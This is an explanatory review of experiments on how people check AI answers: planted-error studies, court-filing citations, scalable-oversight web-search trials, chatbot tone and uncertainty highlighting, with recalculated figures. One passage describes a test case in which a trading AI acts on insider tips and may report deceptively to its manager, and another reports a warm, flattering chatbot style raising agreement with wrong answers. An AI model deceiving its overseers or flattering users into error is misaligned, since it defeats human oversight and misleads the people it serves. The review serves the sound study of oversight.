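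Most of the errors that students avoided with the assistant were rejections of valid filings. The published figures imply that, when checking the last payment date, students working alone rejected about 42 valid filings and missed three defective ones. With the assistant, they rejected about 23 and missed one. The reason is probably that someone who can't find a date in 55 pages concludes that it isn't there, and a highlighted page lets them correct that mistake in seconds.

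A citation is less useful when the evidence is missing. If the assistant marks a requirement "not satisfied" because no document supports it, it has no passage to quote, and a reviewer who doubts the recommendation still has to read the file. The study can't show much about how well people catch missing evidence, because the reviewed cases contained only about 90 defects across all seven requirements. On the debtor's address, students found about 13 of 19 defects alone and 12 with the assistant.

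Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but somewhat fewer than students who reviewed the same cases without it, so there was some overreliance. The results appear as counts on a chart, without an overall catch rate.

The published accuracy figures imply that the assistant made about 104 wrong recommendations out of 1,428, and that students who used it made about 90 errors. If the students caught more than half of the assistant's mistakes, fewer than 52 of their errors came from accepting its advice, and roughly 38 or more came from rejecting correct recommendations, even though they could read the cited passages.

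### Noticing an error and acting on it

A reviewer can doubt an AI's answer and still accept it. Most experiments record only the final decision, which doesn't show whether the reviewer missed an error or noticed it and did nothing. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured the two separately.

EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos for a particular kind of learner. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos without it, scoring ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing from 1 to 5. They then saw EduPanel's score and reasons for each quality, rated how far they agreed with the score, and could change their own rating. The researchers had replaced some of EduPanel's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points from the original. They told the raters to verify the scores because EduPanel could be wrong, but didn't tell them about these changes.

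If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the raters caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers judged valid. They also objected to 10% of the correct scores. Larger errors were easier to notice, but the raters caught only 55% when the planted score was four points off, the most the scale allows.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors did worse than the EduPanel raters. The doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. The tasks are too different to compare closely, and the EduPanel raters had an advantage because they had already formed a view of each video and the researchers had kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video.

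The raters changed their own rating 21% of the time after seeing a planted error in the AI's score and 17% of the time after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad AI score without changing their own. But keeping the original rating is usually the right response to a bad score. If a rater gave the pacing a 4 and the AI then gave it a 1, the rater should object to the 1 and keep the 4.

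Few ratings moved toward the planted errors. The researchers report that 17% of revised ratings did, which would be about 11 of the 312 ratings involved. But they compare this figure with a percentage of all ratings, and if the 17% is also a percentage of all ratings, the number is about 53. Either way, at least 83% of the ratings didn't move toward the wrong score, although the raters objected to it only 44% of the time, because their earlier ratings protected them from many errors they never noticed.

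People who are reluctant to revise their answers can leave errors in place when the AI is right. Where the researchers hadn't altered the AI's scores, the raters' average distance from the reference rating fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw those scores. The improvement may have come partly from rating the videos a second time, since no group did so without the AI. One researcher also set the reference ratings after consulting the AI's comments. With references based only on the raters' first scores, the improvement shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

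The consequences of missing an error therefore depend on whose answer stands when the reviewer does nothing. In the EduPanel experiment, the person's own rating stood. With a prefilled subtask, Gemini's answer stands, so every error that the reviewer overlooks, or notices but doesn't correct, remains. Rating everything first avoids this but saves no time.

Correcting an error also takes effort, which Huang and colleagues call the repair cost in their model. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people reviewing labels filled in by an AI and found a weak tendency to underreport errors, which saved them work.

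An example from Shi and colleagues shows how someone might doubt an answer and accept it anyway. A trading AI had bought shares after insider tips, and reviewers judged whether its report to its manager was deceptive. The three working alone correctly said no, with confidence ratings of 75%, 75% and 50%. The three who saw Sonnet's candidates all said yes, the answer Sonnet preferred, with ratings of 50%, 25% and 50%. The two groups were different people, so the low ratings don't prove that Sonnet changed anyone's mind.

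### A cited passage or a ready answer

The court assistant pointed to the passage that could settle the question. The candidate answers and prefilled subtasks gave people something to approve, with reasons from the same model. Checking them required working out much of the answer. EduPanel's reasons referred to things in the video, but a rater might have to watch part of it again to check them. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, the video raters caught fewer than half, and the online workers were right on only about a fifth of the questions the model got wrong.

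This order fits the verification-cost account. Worledge and colleagues similarly suggest that developers look for tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they could produce one. But the three studies differ in many other ways, and no group in the court study saw the passages without a verdict or the verdict without the passages.

The most serious rival explanation is that the court assistant was simply more accurate. Averaged over the seven requirements, it was right about 92.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for students working alone and 93.7% for students who used it. Students would have gained 4.3 of the 5.3 percentage points by accepting every recommendation without checking it.

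The results from the safety study can be applied to a more accurate AI as a rough test. Candidate answers added 7.3 points where Sonnet was right and cost 16.1 where it was wrong. If people had responded in the same way to an AI that was right 92.7% of the time, the overall change would have been

0.927 × 7.3 − 0.073 × 16.1 = 5.6 points,

about the same as the gain in the court study. The higher overall accuracy in court therefore isn't evidence that citations made people better at checking. The time saved isn't either, because accepting advice unread is also fast.

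The high catch rate is better evidence, because students who merely approved recommendations would not have caught most of the wrong ones. But the comparison with the safety study is uneven, because people working alone were right on only 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. The law students had also trained for the task, and wrong recommendations were easier for them to correct, since rejecting one automatically gave the right answer.

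The type of task also matters. A reviewer can look up a payment date in the file, but no passage can establish which of two replies a particular user preferred. In the earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues, subtasks raised accuracy on questions about long texts from 37.5% to 62.5% but lowered it to zero on deception questions. Both results come from fewer than 20 questions, but the drop has a clear cause. The model based the subtasks on the subject of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and left out the question of whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

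Xu and colleagues also found that suggested answers helped most when they made verification easier, for example by narrowing a long text to one specific possibility. A suggested answer can therefore help people check if it narrows down where to look and they have the text to check it against.

Being able to look up an answer doesn't guarantee that people will check it. The safety study included 300 factual questions that people could look up, such as identifying a Danish film director from a chain of birth years. Accuracy on these questions fell by 26.3 points when people saw candidate answers. Sonnet had produced the candidates without searching the web, so many were probably wrong. But people could have ignored them and searched for themselves, as those working alone presumably did. Seeing an answer seems to have discouraged some of them from looking for a source.

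To separate these explanations, researchers could give reviewers the same court files with passages only, recommendations only, or both, and plant the same errors in each version. Fact-checkers using Gemini did best when they saw evidence without a verdict, but the result might differ for court files because the assistant's recommendations were much more accurate. The planted errors should include missing documents as well as misread ones, since citations help much less when a document is missing.

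Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the Los Angeles court, where reviewers have four minutes to check a dozen requirements, or 20 seconds each. The students took about 37 seconds each even with the assistant. Court staff have more practice, but if they still can't read the cited passages in that time, they may have to choose which recommendations to accept unchecked.

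## Checking AI answers with web search and cited sources

The law students in the court study had a case file that contained most of the answers, but people who ask a chatbot a medical or legal question usually have no such file. They can question the chatbot further, or search the web and judge the results without training in the subject. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of checking in *Confirmation bias*, a study of scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems that answer questions beyond those people's own knowledge.

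### Questioning the AI

In the first experiment, 192 online workers each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants made their own guess, questioned the AI for as long as they liked, and answered again. They could not use outside sources. The researchers told them that the AI was right most of the time and taught them ways to test it, such as restarting the conversation and rephrasing the question. Participants typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

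They got 55% right before the conversation and 71% after it. If they had given the AI's original answer every time, they would have scored 75%, which is significantly better.

Each of the 192 people had one question that the AI had got wrong, and the published counts show that 72 of them answered it correctly. Since they got 71% right overall, they must have answered about 82% of the other questions correctly, all of which the AI had got right. They therefore gained 72 right answers and lost about 103 by departing from the AI's original answers.

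Not all 72 came from successful checking, either. In 20 cases, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues credit 40, about one in five of the AI's errors, to the participants' questioning, which often led the AI to contradict itself. Questioning would probably catch fewer errors from a newer AI that makes consistent mistakes.

Half the participants first read two arguments the AI wrote, one for each option. They did better than the others when the AI's original answer was wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved. Participants who read the arguments also gave probabilities that were slightly further from the truth on average, probably because the others put more confidence in an AI that was usually right.

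The researchers promised half of the participants a £6 bonus if another AI, by imitating their way of questioning, became at least ten percentage points more accurate on different questions. The promise made no significant difference, and nobody earned the bonus. Because the bonus wasn't for right answers, the result provides little evidence about paying people for accuracy, which did reduce overreliance in the maze tasks.

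An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, because people who talked with an AI outperformed both people and the AI working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they were wrong. This would make sense if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest. That strategy lets a person with an AI outperform either alone without any checking, but it stops working once the AI knows everything the person knows. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy.

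### Twenty minutes of research per answer

The second experiment gave people much more time and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The subjects were contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, people followed these steps:

1. They estimated the probability that each of the two options was right.
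2. They read a long, step-by-step answer from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and revised their estimate.
3. They searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer. In one translation task, GPT-4 had chosen between two sentences because one Lojban word meant "cry" and another meant "scream". Its research questions suggested looking up both words.

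Participants earned $17.50 per question, so they lost nothing by taking the time to check. Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer.

| Source of the final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Web search alone | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer, then web search | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions, then web search | 73% |

Each participant spent about 16 hours on research and was no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Scores varied far more among the ten people without AI than among the others. Two of the ten scored about 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the same AI answers may have pulled those 106 people's scores toward the AI's own, but ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers held the best researchers back.

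The research questions didn't help. In the first wave of 67 participants, people who had them did slightly worse than people who didn't (72% against 74%). *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, gives a likely reason. Specialists reviewed the research questions for GPT-4's 12 wrong answers and judged only 39% of the questions likely to steer a non-expert toward the right answer. The same model had written both the answers and the questions for testing them, so the same oversight could easily affect both. People with the questions moved toward GPT-4's wrong answers as much as everyone else did, but less toward its right ones.

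Most worryingly, people's confidence rose when they read GPT-4's answer and rose again after they researched it, even when the answer was wrong.

### Why confidence in wrong answers rose

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, notice and remember information that supports what we already believe. A person who expects the AI to be right may search for its claims and give most weight to the pages that agree. Wrong answers also tend to contain many true statements. Someone who confirms three steps of a legal argument may feel surer of the conclusion even though the fourth step is wrong.

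Participants' notes fit this account. One person, who had become more confident in a wrong answer, wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Treating a lack of contradiction as support isn't always a mistake, though. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and a search finds a contradiction for 40% of its wrong answers and for none of its right ones. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to

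0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.60) = 83%.

A person can therefore reason correctly and become surer of a wrong answer, but their average confidence across many wrong answers should fall. This person would end up 83% confident in six out of ten and drop to zero on the other four, so their average would fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment, average confidence rose instead.

Confirmation bias could explain the rise, but so could people overestimating what a search can reveal. Suppose people start out 75% confident in each answer and believe that their searches expose 40% of wrong answers, when they really expose 5%. They would become 83% confident in the 95% of wrong answers that their searches miss, and their average confidence in wrong answers would rise to 79%. They could make this mistake even if they read every page fairly, and it would be easy to make in an unfamiliar subject, where people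 can't tell how much they have missed.

Web sources may also favour the wrong option on some questions, which could be why GPT-4 got them wrong. Researchers could test this by asking a large group to research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer. The ten people without AI are too few for this test.

The instructions and the flat pay can't fully explain why people became more confident in wrong answers. In the first wave, people who finished early had to spend the rest of the 20 minutes verifying claims in GPT-4's answer, which kept their attention on that answer. The researchers dropped this rule for the second wave of 39 people and added a bonus of $15 for each right answer, but confidence in wrong answers still rose. People in the second wave could also research for longer than 20 minutes, but few did. The bonus gave them little reason to, because if another 20 minutes exposed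 one in ten of the AI's errors, they would earn an average of 0.25 × 0.10 × $15, or about 38 cents.

People did pick up some useful information. Over the whole process, they moved toward GPT-4's answer more when it was right than when it was wrong. During the research itself, the odds they gave to the right option roughly doubled on average, but this average would also have risen if people had simply become surer of everything GPT-4 told them, since it was right three times out of four.

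Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker among experts or on answers that are easier to evaluate.

### Who looks elsewhere

The freelancers had to search, but the 199 participants in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) could choose whether to. Each person answered six factual questions with four options each. A chatbot's answer, with links to sources, appeared beside each question, and a button opened Google's results in a new tab. People could also send the chatbot messages or use any other site. The chatbot's first answer was wrong for three of the six questions. A browser extension recorded the addresses that people visited.

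Eighty-two people opened at least one ordinary website for every question, 54 did so for some questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people opened one. They were more likely to do so when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this belief predicted its errors poorly and also led them to reject correct answers.

The links in the chatbot's answers accounted for only about 1% of visits to ordinary websites. People who checked nearly always found their own sources. Low click rates on cited sources, such as those in Google's AI summaries, may therefore understate how much people check. But these participants were probably more willing than most to check, because many people left the study when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them.

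People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sites and more likely to send further messages to the same chatbot. Yazan and colleagues interpret these messages as asking the chatbot to check itself. They analysed the number of messages rather than their content, so some may have had another purpose. They also measured trust after the task, so people who had found an error may already have lost some trust by then.

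Asking the same chatbot again can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried them again with follow-up prompts, such as asking why its answer might be wrong. They kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, but a model that has misunderstood a question may well do so again.

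In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, visiting more ordinary websites did not predict more right answers. The choice of questions helps explain this, because the researchers picked ones on which sources conflict and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009 as correct, but many pages give 2000, when Estonia created a legal basis for access. Someone who searched until they found a page that agreed with the chatbot could easily confirm its mistake. Web search would probably help more with questions on which reliable sources agree.

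People who consulted other AI tools more often got more questions right, and the researchers suggest consulting them as a way to verify answers. But people did no better on questions where they used other AI tools more than usual. People who are good at finding answers may simply be more likely to use these tools.

### A warm tone

Yazan and colleagues also varied how friendly the chatbot sounded. Half the participants got answers in a neutral style. The others got the same information with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a cheerful offer to explore the topic further.

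The warm tone had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but it made them more likely to choose the chatbot's answer when that answer was wrong. The researchers estimated that someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer given in a neutral tone would have about a 67% chance if the tone were warm.

The researchers present this as an effect on wrong answers, but the evidence that it is specific to wrong answers is weak. The estimate for right answers was almost as large, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 66%, and narrowly missed statistical significance. A warm tone may therefore make people agree more with whatever the chatbot says. The warm tone also had no significant effect on accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, so the harm is less certain than the rise in agreement suggests.

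### Links and explanations under an answer

People rarely clicked on the chatbot's links in that experiment, but links may help when they are the only way to check. The main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested this with 308 people. They answered eight yes-or-no questions about obscure facts, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An invented AI called Theta also answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search for themselves.

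Explanations made people agree more with Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Links increased agreement with right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced agreement with wrong ones, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

This fits the verification-cost account, because a link takes the reader to evidence outside the AI's own argument. But the researchers controlled only whether links appeared, and people chose whether to open them, so the benefit may have come mostly from people who would have been careful anyway.

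The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot test got right, so many participants would have picked the wrong answer even without Theta, but the comparison between answers with and without links is still fair.

In the smaller ChatGPT study, ChatGPT provided sources in 47 of the 95 attempts at a question, often because participants asked for them, and participants checked them in 30 of those 47. When they checked sources for a wrong answer, they ended up with the right answer seven times and ChatGPT's wrong one four times. Participants were thinking aloud on a video call with a researcher, so they probably checked more than they would alone.

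In one of these checks, the question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and a participant accepted its calculation before looking at the sources and noticing the mistake. The participant only had to find one fact that clearly contradicted the answer. The freelancers who researched surgery and contract law rarely had such an easy test.

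### Highlighting doubtful figures

AI search saves people the work of opening and comparing pages, but they may miss errors that this work would expose. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They asked 90 people to compare five pairs of sport utility vehicles and choose the one in each pair with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5.

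AI search cut the average time people spent on each pair of vehicles from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On the first four pairs, people were about equally accurate with AI search (95%) and ordinary search (92%). The fifth pair included a Toyota for which the AI often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. On this pair, 47% of people chose correctly with AI search, compared with 93% with ordinary search.

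The 47% who chose correctly had all received the right figures from the AI, whose answers depended on how people worded their query. The other 27 of the 51 people got a wrong figure. None caught the error, and all chose the wrong vehicle. Nobody asked about the figure again, although it was suspiciously small for such a large vehicle and each person could make up to ten queries per pair. People also rated AI search as no less reliable than ordinary search.

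For the office worker whose time is worth 50 cents a minute, ordinary search costs an extra 90 cents per question. If an error costs $20 and ordinary search prevents 93% of the errors that wrong AI figures would cause, it is worth the extra time when the AI gives a wrong figure in more than

$0.90 ÷ (0.93 × $20) = 4.8% of questions.

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people use AI search to choose between vehicles in three pairs. For two of the three groups, the tool highlighted a figure in red if the model had assigned it a probability of 50% or less. One of these groups also saw the other figures in green. The first reply about the last pair often contained a wrong figure that the model had assigned a low probability. For that pair, 26% of people chose the right vehicle without highlighting, 53% with red alone, and 58% with red and green.

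The improvement came mainly from people who asked again. Among those whose first query covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question, compared with two of 19 without it. On the previous pair, where the figures were mostly right, only five of 24 people with highlighting asked one. The red figures therefore led people to do extra work mostly where it was needed.

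Asking a follow-up question was an unusually good check in this experiment because the researchers gave the AI the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair. Outside the laboratory, the same model might repeat its mistake. Highlighting can't warn people about errors the model makes with high confidence. About half of the people who could have used the warning didn't ask again.

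### Starting a check, keeping it independent and reading the result

A figure shown in red can prompt people to check an answer, but it doesn't make their check independent of that answer. A web search can repeat the AI's error if the person searches only for the AI's own claims or if the search returns the same misleading pages the AI relied on.

The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues gives a rough idea of what independence is worth. People who searched without seeing the AI's answer were right 73% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on

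0.73 × 0.75 + 0.27 × 0.25 = 61.5% of the questions,

and the answer they agreed on would be right 89% of the time. On the other 38.5%, the AI would be right only 53% of the time. The person couldn't settle those disagreements by choosing a side, but would know which questions to take to an expert. Someone who has already read the AI's answer may end up agreeing with it because of what they read, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence. The real benefit of independence would be smaller than this estimate, since questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people as well.

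People won't have time for an independent search on every answer. A quicker approach is to decide before searching what would prove the answer wrong, and then look for that. The worker with the lease could look for a later clause that changes the notice period, instead of another mention of sixty days. Finding no such clause is reassuring only if the worker has read the whole lease.

Before each search, researchers could ask participants how likely they would be to find an error if the AI's answer contained one, then compare these estimates with the actual catch rate. If people expect to catch 40% of errors but catch 5%, telling them the true rate might reduce their confidence in wrong answers. If their estimates are accurate but their confidence in wrong answers still rises, confirmation bias would be the more likely cause, and hiding the AI's answer until after the search might work better.
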